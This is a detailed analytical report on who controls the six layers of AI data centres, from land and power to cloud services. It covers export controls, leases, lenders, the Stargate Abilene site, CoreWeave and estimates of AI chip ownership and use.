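# Who controls each layer of AI infrastructure, from land to cloud

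## The six layers of an AI data centre, and what it means to control one

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses specialised chips for training and running artificial intelligence models. The best-known chips are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. These chips use so much electricity that the power supply limits how many a site can hold, so the industry measures sites in megawatts. Some analysts reserve the word "hyperscale" for sites that can draw more than 100 megawatts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*. The largest American projects reach at least a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), which would supply around a million homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

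A single company seldom does all the work at an AI data centre. A property developer may hold the land and a utility may hold the power lines, while a cloud company from another country owns the machines and rents them to a customer in a third country. Each answers to at least one government. Who controls the site therefore depends on which part of it and what kind of control one means. The table below divides the work into six layers, roughly in the order a site is developed.

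| Layer | Work | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Land and power | Site, permits, grid connection or on-site generation | Developer, landowner, electricity utility |
| 2. Construction | Building shell, electrical distribution, cooling plant | Contractor working for the developer or a cloud company |
| 3. Hardware | AI chips, servers, network equipment | Cloud or AI company, buying from chip and server makers |
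| 4. Integration | Installing and cabling the racks, loading the software, testing | Server maker, outside consultant or the owner's engineers |
| 5. Operations | Power, cooling, security and physical access, day to day | Site operator |
| 6. Cloud | Selling use of the machines over a network | Cloud provider |

### From an empty field to a running job

For a one-gigawatt site on open land in the United States, layer 1 begins as property work. A developer finds the parcel, takes an option on it, asks the utility how much power it can deliver and by when, and goes before the zoning board. Heller, in *The AI Infrastructure Building Boom*, lists fibre, cooling, tax treatment and local political tolerance among the things that make a parcel usable. The time this takes depends heavily on the local grid. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power supply, reports that bottlenecks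 in power systems and supply chains have stalled many projects.

Layer 1 costs little compared with the later layers. Meta's two-gigawatt Hyperion campus in Louisiana is to get its own transmission line from the utility Entergy, which Data Center World says will cost $1.2 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, estimates that a site costs roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. The line therefore comes to about 2 per cent of the campus's cost, but the rest of the campus would be of little use without it.

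Layer 2 is construction. A contractor builds the shell and installs the electrical and cooling equipment, often under a single engineering, procurement and construction contract. *From Cloud to Compliance*, a guide by Kurzer, Chally and colleagues at the law firm Vinson & Elkins, warns that such contracts rarely cover the losses caused by delay. If the builder finishes eight months late, every lease and service agreement that relied on the completion date is at risk.

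The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Reaching full size can take longer, because campuses open in stages. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, two buildings were probably running by September 2025, ten months before Epoch AI expected the campus to pass a gigawatt. Among the American sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the shortest time was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. These times start with construction, so they leave out most of layer 1.

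Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that an AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Layers 1 and 2 (land, shell, labour, and mechanical and electrical equipment) made up $14 billion of that, a little under a third. Bernstein analysts, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, likewise put mechanical and electrical systems at close to one-third of spending, with generators and turbines at about 6 per cent and transformers at about 5. Generators can be counted in either layer 1 or layer 2, and a developer who generates power on site will have a much more expensive layer 1 than one who buys from the grid.

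The other $30 billion pays for layer 3, the hardware. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, find the same proportions for a single rack. A rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of land, building, cooling and electrical systems, and roughly two-thirds of that is the rack itself. A later model from Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, has a lower total of $38 billion per gigawatt. Chip design and manufacture are upstream of this layer. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers. In early 2025, Kurzer and colleagues gave lead times for high-end chips of between a few months and most of a year.

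Buyers also have to return to layer 3 during the building's life. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (2025) treats hardware refresh as a separate stage between building and operation. The time between refreshes greatly affects the owner's costs. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year with the capital outlay spread over its useful life. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A chip supplier, and any government with a say over that supplier, can therefore decide again every few years whether a site that is already running gets new chips.

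Layer 4 turns delivered racks into a working cluster. Engineers connect power and liquid cooling, cable thousands of chips together to work on one problem, load the software and test the result. Epoch AI's default assumption is that a typical site needs 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to cover interior fit-out, rack installation and network integration. Sites take longer where cooling or power is late. Epoch AI's cost model doesn't list integration separately, but Bernstein gives figures for the equipment, with network switches at around 3 per cent of the budget and network cards, data-processing cards and copper cabling at another 2 to 3 per cent each. Kurzer and colleagues note that owners outside the largest companies often depend on consultants for this work, and a consultant who sets up a cluster may well hold its passwords for a time.

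At layer 5, the site operator takes over, with electricians, cooling technicians and guards working around the clock. In Epoch AI's model, running costs are $0.9 billion a year, about a tenth of the annual total, while servers account for 60 per cent. Electricity makes up roughly $0.6 billion of the running costs, calculated from the model's inputs of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71 per cent utilisation and a 14 per cent overhead, chiefly for cooling.

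Running a job for an outside customer requires layer 6. The customer's engineers log in to the cloud provider's software, perhaps from another continent. The software checks the account, finds free chips, connects them to the customer's data, starts the program and counts the hours. This works even if the customer doesn't know where the building is and its guards don't know whose job is running.

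Layer 6 consists largely of software and staff that a provider spreads over many sites, so its cost is harder to isolate than its income. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the large cloud providers quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent the equivalent of that $4.5 million rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. A fully used rack would pay for itself in about a year. Big customers negotiate their own contracts, so actual margins are probably thinner than list prices suggest.

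### How other accounts divide the same site

The six layers are a working division, and there seems to be no official numbered scheme. The nearest numbered list is in a vendor's *Sovereign AI Blueprint*, a sales document for companies that want to build. It lists seven stages of a project, beginning with land, water and clean power, but does not identify who ends up controlling each part.

*Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, by the OECD, a body of mostly high-income countries, is the fullest official account. It describes chip design, fabrication and packaging in detail, then covers data centres and cloud computing, connectivity, and energy and water. Energy corresponds to part of layer 1, and chips to what lies upstream of layer 3. Construction, integration, operations and cloud services, however, fall largely under the single heading of data centres and cloud. This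 grouping is reasonable for a competition authority, because the biggest cloud companies do most of these things themselves. It is less helpful where one company guards the building and another sells the computing.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, look further upstream still. They argue that computing capacity, or compute, gives governments a good means of governing AI because it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable, meaning that someone can physically keep others from using the chips, and because a few firms dominate its supply chain. They identify concentration in chip design, the lithography that prints the finest circuits, and fabrication, all of which come before layer 3. Their summary treats the data centre as a single object that hosts the chips, so the scheme is good for explaining who can block chip sales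 but less useful for explaining who can keep a given user off the chips afterwards.

Writers merge layers 5 and 6 more often than any other pair. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) puts cloud and compute providers in one role. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) counts a company as a data centre's operator if it either runs the site or provides the cloud service there, so its operator figures combine the two roles. A three-level scheme from researchers at Oxford, associated with the view that the host country is in control, divides the layers differently again.

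The six layers leave out the network between sites. The OECD gives connectivity a separate heading, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) makes optical networks one of three layers, alongside data centres and the systems that monitor and steer them. Cruzes works for a maker of optical equipment and may be inclined to rate optical networks highly. Still, a remote customer loses the use of the machines if the cable fails, just as they would if the power failed.

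### Three actors and five powers

Most disputes about a finished site involve three actors. The site operator runs the building (layer 5). The customer is the company or government body whose work runs on the machines. There may also be a cloud provider between them, which sells access to the machines over a network (layer 6). It may or may not own the chips or the building. One company can fill all three roles, as Google does when it runs its Gemini models in its own data centres. In colocation, a customer rents space, power and cooling in someone else's building and brings its own servers, so there may be no cloud provider.

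When people say that one of these actors "controls" a data centre, they may have any of five powers in mind.

Ownership is the most familiar form of control. An owner can sell, mortgage or lease the property and collect the income, but owning a building does not give access to the tenants' servers. The largest data-centre deal to date, according to the law firm Freshfields, is the $40 billion acquisition of Aligned Data Centers, a Texas company with sites across the Americas, by BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners.

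Whoever holds the keys, usually the site operator, controls physical access. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025), a computer-security paper, describes how a malicious colocation provider could install its own hardware inside a customer's server and read data as it passes to and from memory. The paper treats this as a threat that engineers should design against. Carrying it out would take much more skill than cutting the power.

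Administrator access is the ability to give the machines commands. The same paper uses it to distinguish cloud providers from colocation providers. A cloud provider controls the hypervisor, the program that divides each server among users, whereas a colocation provider leaves the customer in full control of the software. The trade publication BTW Media gives the example of Northern Data, where a separate software company is part of the control layer for about 22,000 GPUs. Its article argues that whoever manages admission, scheduling, identity and storage controls the capacity a customer can actually use, regardless of who owns the chips. That is persuasive, though this control lasts only while the machines have electricity.

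A fourth power is refusal, which requires no access to the machines. Data Center World reports that the city council of Tucson, Arizona, turned down Amazon's Project Blue after residents objected to its water use and secrecy. A utility can also decline to connect a site, and a chip maker can decline to sell to it. A council has most of its leverage before construction, while a supplier of spare parts or software updates keeps some for as long as the site runs.

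The last form of control is the power to compel another holder by law, which in practice belongs to governments. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to bar data-centre operators and other essential entities from using, in their key assets, components from suppliers it designates as high-risk. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, operators could also have to remove components already in place and could face fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under such a law the Commission would act entirely through the companies that own and have access to the equipment, without owning or having access to it itself.

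Different parties can use these powers against each other at a single site. In *Oil to algorithms*, an Arab News article on the United Arab Emirates' data-centre plans, the analyst Sam Winter-Levy says that Washington could withdraw or limit export licences, and that the Gulf states could freeze payments or even try to seize the chips. Washington would be refusing supply, while seizing the chips would depend on physical access, backed by the host state's police.

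### Territory and nationality

A government needs a legal ground to compel someone. International law recognises several, and two of them matter most for data centres. Richardson and colleagues explain that the territorial principle lets a state exercise jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad.

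If an American company runs a data centre in Norway, Norway can claim authority over it because the building is there, and the United States can because the company is American. The American claim rests on what lawyers call a jurisdictional hook, a legal ground for claiming authority over something outside a government's territory. The United States and China have both used such hooks in laws that require their companies to comply with government requests for data, wherever the data is stored.

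Nationality is harder to apply than location, because a parent company in one country may own a subsidiary incorporated in another, with investors in a third. Richardson and colleagues go by where the company has its headquarters, which is simple and usually sensible, though a court might look at the subsidiary instead.

They also caution against treating a legal claim as control. Several governments can claim the same data centre at once, and how much control each gets depends on its means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A state with plenty of legal sovereignty but little operational sovereignty depends on someone at layer 5 or 6 to carry out its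 orders.

### How US export controls work

The United States can also exert control over data centres abroad through its export rules on the chips inside them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these rules. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes them as they stood in February 2026.

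BIS's basic tool for controlling exports is the licence. Advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them and certain kinds of memory are on a list of controlled items, and for many destinations a seller needs a licence before shipping them. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions.

Export licences can carry conditions that bind parties other than the seller. When BIS moved certain chip exports to China from a policy of denial to case-by-case review, it made approval depend on, among other things, know-your-customer checks, which require the recipient to screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network. A condition on a sale at layer 3 therefore creates a duty at layer 6. Suppliers to some foreign sites can also avoid applying for a licence for each shipment. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,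 describes the Data Center Validated End-User programme, under which BIS approves an operator in advance and suppliers may then export to it as long as it keeps to strict compliance measures.

American export rules can still apply to a chip after delivery, regardless of where it is or the nationality of its holder. Suppose a company in Malaysia has lawfully received a shipment of servers. Sending them to another country is a re-export, and handing them to a different firm in Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Either may need American permission, even though no American is involved any longer. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States applies the same treatment to some goods that were never in America, on the ground that their makers used American technology.

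The Entity List names companies and organisations, and an exporter needs a licence for transactions that involve them. Dealing with a listed party without a licence is a violation even if the exporter does so unknowingly. Other rules, such as those on military-intelligence uses, depend on what the exporter knows, but the regulations define knowledge broadly enough to include awareness that something is highly probable. In July 2025 an exporter paid $140 million in the first BIS settlement to rest on that definition.

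General Prohibition 10 extends the rules beyond exporters. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. This could cover a site operator that maintains smuggled servers or a bank that lends against them.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by rationing chips country by country, using a measure of chip power called total processing performance (TPP). It would have allowed far more to American cloud companies and close allies than to others. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. CSET describes the rule as rescinded, but Morgan Lewis found it still in the regulations in February 2026 and warned companies that a later administration could revive it.

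Licences, re-exports and transfers all concern goods that change hands or cross a border. A customer who rents chips over a network does not take possession of them. This kind of remote access, including a November 2026 rule on it, is part of the question of which layer export rules should apply to.

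## Who holds which layers in the usual business arrangements

The table shows five common ways companies divide the six layers. Each cell names the actor that usually controls the layer and the main power it has there. The landlord is whoever owns the building, and a neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips.

| Layer | Hyperscaler builds for itself | Hyperscaler leases a whole building | Colocation, customer's own machines | Neocloud in a leased building | Government-sponsored site, foreign operator |
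|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Land and power | Hyperscaler: ownership (the utility can refuse power) | Landlord: ownership, refusal of expansion | Colocation company: ownership, refusal of more power | Landlord, often a former bitcoin miner: ownership of site and grid connection | Government or state-backed company: ownership, permits |
| 2. Construction | Hyperscaler: choice of design and contractor | Landlord: ownership, building to the tenant's specification | Colocation company: ownership, choice of design | Landlord: ownership of the shell (the neocloud may pay for the interior) | Local developer or joint venture: ownership |
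| 3. Hardware | Hyperscaler: ownership | Hyperscaler: ownership | Customer: ownership | Neocloud: ownership, with the chips pledged to lenders | Foreign firm or joint venture: ownership, within export licences |
| 4. Integration | Hyperscaler: administrator access | Hyperscaler: administrator access | Customer or its contractor: administrator access | Neocloud: administrator access | Foreign firm: administrator access |
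| 5. Operations | Hyperscaler: physical access | Landlord, hyperscaler or both: physical access | Colocation company: physical access | Landlord and neocloud: shared physical access | Foreign firm: physical access, subject to compulsion by the host government |
| 6. Cloud | Hyperscaler: administrator access, refusal of customers | Hyperscaler: administrator access, refusal of customers | Usually no provider; the customer has administrator access | Neocloud: administrator access, within long contracts with a few customers | Foreign firm: administrator access (the government may reserve capacity) |

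Individual contracts depart from this pattern, most often at layer 5. Readers can check the arrangements in Texas, which exempts large data centres from sales tax and publishes the names of the companies behind each one. The Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas* lists these companies, with entries up to November 2026. The Comptroller's *Qualifying Data Centers Frequently Asked Questions* defines the owner as whoever owns the building, the operator as whoever controls access to the data centre, and the occupant as whoever contracts to place equipment there for its own use.

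A company must register in one of these roles to claim the exemption, so firms have a tax reason to register as operators even if they do little of the daily work. The register is better evidence of who has rights at a site than of who staffs it.

### What each contract gives the landlord

A hyperscaler that builds for itself has no landlord. The Texas register lists Microsoft as owner, occupant and operator at several San Antonio sites, and Amazon as all three at Pecos Ranch. Such a company can move chips from outside customers to its own researchers without anyone's permission, as long as it keeps its promises to those customers. It still depends on the utility and the chip supplier. The construction contractor loses physical control at handover and normally keeps only a duty to repair defects.

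When a hyperscaler leases a whole building, the landlord normally gets rent for ten years or more, a right to inspect on notice, and a say over structural changes and any transfer of the lease. It can also end the lease if the tenant stops paying. The lease normally denies the landlord free entry to the data halls, any login to the servers and any choice over what they compute, but it can restrict use in broader terms. For example, Law Insider's *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025) between the Texas Tech University System and a company called Fermi has separate schedules of restricted uses, permitted subtenants and sublease requirements.

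Either the landlord or the tenant can hold layer 5 under such a lease. At Red Oak, near Dallas, Compass Datacenters owns and operates buildings that Microsoft occupies. At the Stingray site, a subsidiary of the former bitcoin miner Cipher owns the building, and Amazon occupies and operates it. Microsoft therefore depends on its landlord's staff for access in a way that Amazon does not.

Colocation leaves more control with the landlord. The customer often has a licence or service agreement instead of a lease, and may share the building with other customers. The colocation company controls the entrance and the power and cooling equipment, caps how much power each customer draws, and can usually suspend service for non-payment or in an emergency. It normally has no right to open the customer's servers or log in to them. Blue Owl, an investment firm that buys data centres and leases them whole,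 tells investors that its model gives technology companies more control than colocation does. The firm is selling that model, but its claim is fair for building access and cooling.

The Texas register probably omits most colocation, since each registered data centre must cover at least 100,000 square feet and may have only one occupant. Its closest examples to colocation include a data centre in Lewisville, which a property company owns and operates and the bank Wells Fargo occupies.

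A neocloud adds another company to the chain. *Neoclouds*, measuredai's 2026 analysis of six such companies, describes landlords who learned to secure cheap power while mining bitcoin. The neocloud leases a building from one of them for 10 to 15 years, fills it with chips and rents the computing to a few large customers. The landlord's work varies a good deal between leases. In Ward County, Texas, the neocloud Nscale pays for taxes, insurance, maintenance and construction, so its landlord, Ionic Digital, mainly collects rent on a power connection. Where the neocloud Fluidstack is the tenant, the landlord finances and builds the finished data centre.

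Under the lease, a neocloud's landlord, like a hyperscaler's, controls neither the servers nor the choice of work they do. The lease may also limit what the landlord can do with spare power. At Ward County, for example, Nscale has a right of first refusal over another 377 megawatts, so Ionic must offer that capacity to Nscale before bringing in another tenant.

Arrangements at government-sponsored sites are the least settled. A government may contribute land, power, permits or money, while a foreign company brings the chips, engineers and software. Nvidia calls these government-backed investments "sovereign AI", and Epoch AI estimates that they made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that companies, not states, appear to own most of these projects. A state that is only a landlord has roughly the same control as a private landlord, plus its legal power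 to compel, which matters most on the large Gulf campuses.

The European Union's planned AI gigafactories, which would each have more than 100,000 advanced chips, are to be public-private partnerships. Public money would cover up to about 35 per cent of eligible capital costs, and private partners would bear most of the running costs. Clifford Chance's *Strategic AI infrastructure* (2025) advises that effective European control should extend to administrator access, encryption keys, the route by which software updates arrive and logs that reveal tampering, all of which concern layers 4 to 6. A government could therefore own the land and pay a third of the capital cost, but still lack control by that standard unless it negotiated these terms into the contract.

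### Stargate at Abilene, layer by layer

Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), an early survey of the industry, estimated that the world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. Each of the eight Stargate buildings at Abilene, Texas, supplies about 100 megawatts to its servers alone. OpenAI is the best-known company at the site, but it does not appear in the state register for any of the eight buildings.

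**Layer 1.** Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the land and is the campus's master developer, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), a local development agency. Lancium built a 200-megawatt substation, began building a second with a capacity of one gigawatt, and leases part of the campus to Crusoe, a data-centre developer. In November 2024, when fewer buildings were planned, the lease covered about 90 acres, according to the Texas Economic Development Council (2024). In *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025), Lancium's chief executive says the company's role is limited to the land and the power infrastructure.

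Lancium does not control all the power. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) lists 300 megawatts of on-site generation as part of the project that Crusoe and its investors are funding. Oracle (2025) says in a fact sheet that the campus will draw mainly on the Texas grid and that the gas turbines will ultimately serve as backup. The servers alone need 824 megawatts, so 300 megawatts of turbines could not keep the whole campus running if the grid connection failed. This dependence on the grid gives Lancium and the grid companies considerable leverage in principle, although cutting off a paying tenant would presumably breach their contracts.

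**Layer 2.** Crusoe builds the campus with outside investors' money. Crusoe (2025) announced a $15 billion joint venture with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment platform, to fund all eight buildings. According to measuredai, Crusoe sold 92.3 per cent of the campus venture to Blue Owl in October 2024 and kept 7.7 per cent and a $13 million development fee. That sale came before the second phase of funding in May 2025, so the ownership shares in the six later buildings may differ.

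These owners are hard to identify by name in public records. The register lists the building owners as companies such as Abilene DC 3 LLC. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), a construction filing for building 5, lists the owner as Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC, of Denver. Other filings with the department list Abilene DC9, LLC, which owns a ninth building, at the same Denver office as Crusoe. A regulator who followed the addresses would find the developer but could easily miss Blue Owl, whose funds hold most of the equity, according to measuredai.

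**Layer 3.** Oracle owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the eight buildings have the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips and that the whole site has a capital cost of $31.2 billion. That is $38 billion per gigawatt of server power, the same as in Epoch AI's general cost model, so the cost estimate probably comes from that model rather than from the project's accounts. Press reports from 2025 imply a much higher cost. TechSpot reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on the chips alone, on top of the $15 billion for the buildings. On the press figures, Oracle has much more money in the site than the landlords do. But if the buildings cost $15 billion, Epoch AI's total would leave about $16 billion for Oracle, and the two shares would be roughly equal.

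**Layer 4.** measuredai reports that Oracle also supplies and installs the machines. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI judges that the first building was fully running by late September. Epoch AI now dates full operation of the second building to December 2025. A filing had listed that month as the completion date for the second building's data halls, and satellite images from September still showed construction equipment.

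Accounts conflict on who operates the site (layer 5). Paul Hastings (2024), the law firm that advised Crusoe, described the first two buildings as "designed, built, and managed by Crusoe". Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* says Oracle operates the facilities, while Epoch AI treats Oracle as the chip owner "rather than the facility operator". The state register lists Oracle and Lancium companies as operators of all eight buildings and leaves out Crusoe.

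The register identifies an operator by control of access, so Oracle most likely decides who enters the data halls and Lancium decides who enters the substations and grounds. Crusoe may still maintain the cooling and electrical equipment, but this is the least certain part, because Paul Hastings wrote before the first building opened and the other accounts may use "operate" to mean running the cloud.

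**Layer 6.** The site runs on Oracle's cloud, and OpenAI is the customer. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes 2025 press reports that Oracle had agreed to lease the site for 15 years and that the separate Stargate company had not invested in it. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI estimates the last two were running by November, though Oracle had not given a date for them.

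OpenAI's place at Abilene therefore depends on its contract with Oracle. None of these records show a lease between OpenAI and Lancium or Crusoe. Other AI developers have more direct arrangements at their sites. At Barber Lake, also in Texas, the register lists a Cipher company as owner, Fluidstack as operator and Anthropic as occupant, which by the state's definition means that Anthropic itself has contracted to place equipment in the building.

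Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, could not give Microsoft the eight buildings that Oracle leases, but it was free to choose the tenant for the next two. In September 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced a possible 600-megawatt expansion nearby. Bloomberg and Reuters reported in March 2026 that the two companies had dropped it after long negotiations over financing and a change in OpenAI's needs. Oracle called the reports false. Microsoft then took two further buildings from Crusoe, according to *OpenAI* in the industry directory Baxtel. Converge Digest puts the new Microsoft campus at 900 megawatts.

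### CoreWeave, a cloud company in rented buildings

CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist neoclouds, reported $99.4 billion in contracted future revenue at the end of March 2026, to be served from 49 data centres. Other companies own essentially all of those buildings, according to measuredai. CoreWeave therefore controls layers 3, 4 and 6, shares layer 5 and rents most of the rest. In the Texas register, for example, Galaxy, another company with roots in cryptocurrency, owns the first building at the Helios campus and CoreWeave occupies it. Companies from both groups are listed as operators.

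CoreWeave funds the construction of data centres that it rents from Core Scientific, and recovers up to $1.5 million per megawatt by having its monthly fee halved. It has also tried twice to buy Core Scientific, which rejected an offer in 2024 and whose shareholders voted down a $9 billion deal in October 2025. CoreWeave's offer of a 66 per cent premium suggests that it wanted more than its rights under the lease, although lower rent was probably also a motive. It has since bought a site in New Jersey and begun to build for itself.

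A tenant can leave a project if the landlord falls behind schedule. CoreWeave was to be the main tenant at a two-gigawatt campus that the AI company Poolside planned in West Texas, but it left when Poolside missed the deadline for the first cluster. Before a site opens, a tenant of that size has leverage because the developer needs the lease to raise money. After it opens, the landlord gains leverage because moving tens of thousands of installed chips is slow and costly.

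CoreWeave in turn depends on its customers, especially Microsoft, which accounted for about 67 per cent of its revenue in 2025. These customers reserve large blocks of chips under contracts that last for years. CoreWeave keeps administrator access to the machines but has little freedom to reassign most of them.

A neocloud's building leases last longer than its chips. Landlords want 10 to 15 years, while contracts to use GPUs usually run for two or three years and rarely for more than five. measuredai estimates that a neocloud with a lease of ten and a half years must fill the same building with newly financed chips about three times. Each time, it needs a chip supplier and a lender to agree.

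### How lenders, investors and guarantors gain a say

A lender has no keys or passwords, but it can set conditions before it releases the money. Loan agreements commonly bar the borrower from selling assets, taking on more debt or changing a major contract without the lender's consent. If the borrower defaults, the lender can usually take over the assets that secure the loan.

At Abilene those assets are mainly buildings. JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion of the $15 billion, according to TechSpot. If the joint venture failed, the bank would have a claim on the property and the rent, but the loan would give it no claim on Oracle's chips. A tenant of Oracle's size normally obtains a promise that a lender who takes over the building will honour the lease, so the servers could keep running under a new landlord.

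Loans to neoclouds often give lenders a claim further up the layers, because the borrower pledges the chips themselves as collateral. In March 2026 CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion loan to buy GPUs, backed by a contract from Meta. Signs of such borrowing appear in the Texas register, which lists Coreweave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC as one of the operators of a data centre near Austin. "DDTL" is the industry's abbreviation for the delayed-draw term loans that CoreWeave uses. The occupant at Ward County is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC. An SPV, or special purpose vehicle, is a company that holds particular assets and debts apart from its parent, so that a lender can take control of one site's assets without taking over the whole business.

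Joint ventures separate ownership from operation in another way. According to measuredai, Blue Owl's funds own most of the Abilene venture. An investor with that share would normally vote on a sale, a refinancing or a new lease. It would have no reason to interfere in the data halls, and Oracle's lease would probably prevent it from doing so. Such investors have the most influence when a lease ends or a project runs short of money.

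Guarantors promise to pay if someone else doesn't. Developers need them because few lenders will advance hundreds of millions of dollars on a young neocloud's promise to pay rent. In Ward County, Nvidia guaranteed the first five years of Nscale's rent, up to $860.3 million. In return for that and $60 million in cash, Nvidia received warrants, or rights to buy shares in Nscale at a set price. The guarantee helped finance a building for Nvidia's own products, since Nscale planned to install about 104,000 Nvidia chips there for Microsoft's use.

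Nvidia's guarantee does not appear to give it any right to run the site. Microsoft has a stronger right, because it may step into the lease within 30 days if Nscale becomes insolvent. Microsoft would then go from buying computing at layer 6 to holding the building as a tenant.

Google has made similar arrangements for Fluidstack. At Lake Mariner in New York State, it guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations to the landlord, TeraWulf, and received warrants that could give it about 14 per cent of TeraWulf. If Fluidstack defaults in the first six years, Google must take over the lease. At this site and two others, the guarantee exactly equals the amount the landlord borrowed, while the rent due under the leases is two to seven times as much. This suggests that the guarantee is mainly meant to protect the lenders.

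Chipmakers can also use money to influence layer 3. measuredai argues that neoclouds in which Nvidia has invested have little incentive to install rival chips, and that this leaves Fluidstack and the former bitcoin miners as the natural hosts for Google's TPUs. The argument is plausible but partly circumstantial, because neoclouds also buy Nvidia's chips to meet customer demand. But Nvidia has given CoreWeave a direct incentive to maintain the relationship by committing to buy $6.3 billion of its cloud services through 2032, including capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others.

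### Who owns the world's AI chips

The fullest public estimate of how much AI computing power each company owns is in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rented abroad.

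Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing chipmakers' revenue by typical prices. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. It then assigns the chips to owners using analysts' estimates and company statements, and checks the result against the owners' capital spending. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range.

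Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11 per cent in 2024. Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 per cent for 2025 after checking it against Meta's capital spending. At 11 per cent, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of that spending than in 2024, which Epoch AI thought unlikely when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI capacity.

The five hyperscalers account for only a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Their share of computing power reaches 71 per cent because Epoch AI assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. That rule was reasonable for 2025 but is becoming less so. measuredai describes a scheme in which a special purpose vehicle is to use some $35 billion of debt to buy Google TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, so neither Google nor an AI company would legally own those chips. Epoch AI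 says it will revisit the rule as outside customers begin to buy TPUs.

Epoch AI uses "ownership" informally. It may assign a whole site to one company even if investors own part of it through a joint venture, and it warns against using the figures as a guide to anyone's assets. The estimate is useful for comparing companies, but it does not record which country the chips are in, so it cannot show which governments have territorial jurisdiction over them.

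The most important rule in Epoch AI's ownership data is that rented chips count as the cloud company's, not the AI developer's. The data therefore assigns all of Abilene's chips to Oracle, although OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) counts chips by user instead. The figures below are for December 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents. The last column draws on Epoch AI's notes to its ownership data.

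| AI developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | SpaceX |

OpenAI owned almost no computing power but probably used the most of any AI laboratory, though the estimated range for its use overlaps widely with DeepMind's. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, but DeepMind, its own AI laboratory, used less than a third of them. The rest went to cloud customers, including Anthropic, and to products such as search and advertising.

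The five developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Google's five million were a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million and a share of about 30 per cent for the five developers. Epoch AI says more cautiously that their share was probably under half. Some of the gap between the two estimates may come from chips that had been delivered but not yet switched on. On either estimate, a rule that covered only the leading AI developers would miss most of the world's AI chips. A rule that covered the five hyperscalers would reach most of the chips, but regulators would need the hyperscalers' help to find out who was using them.

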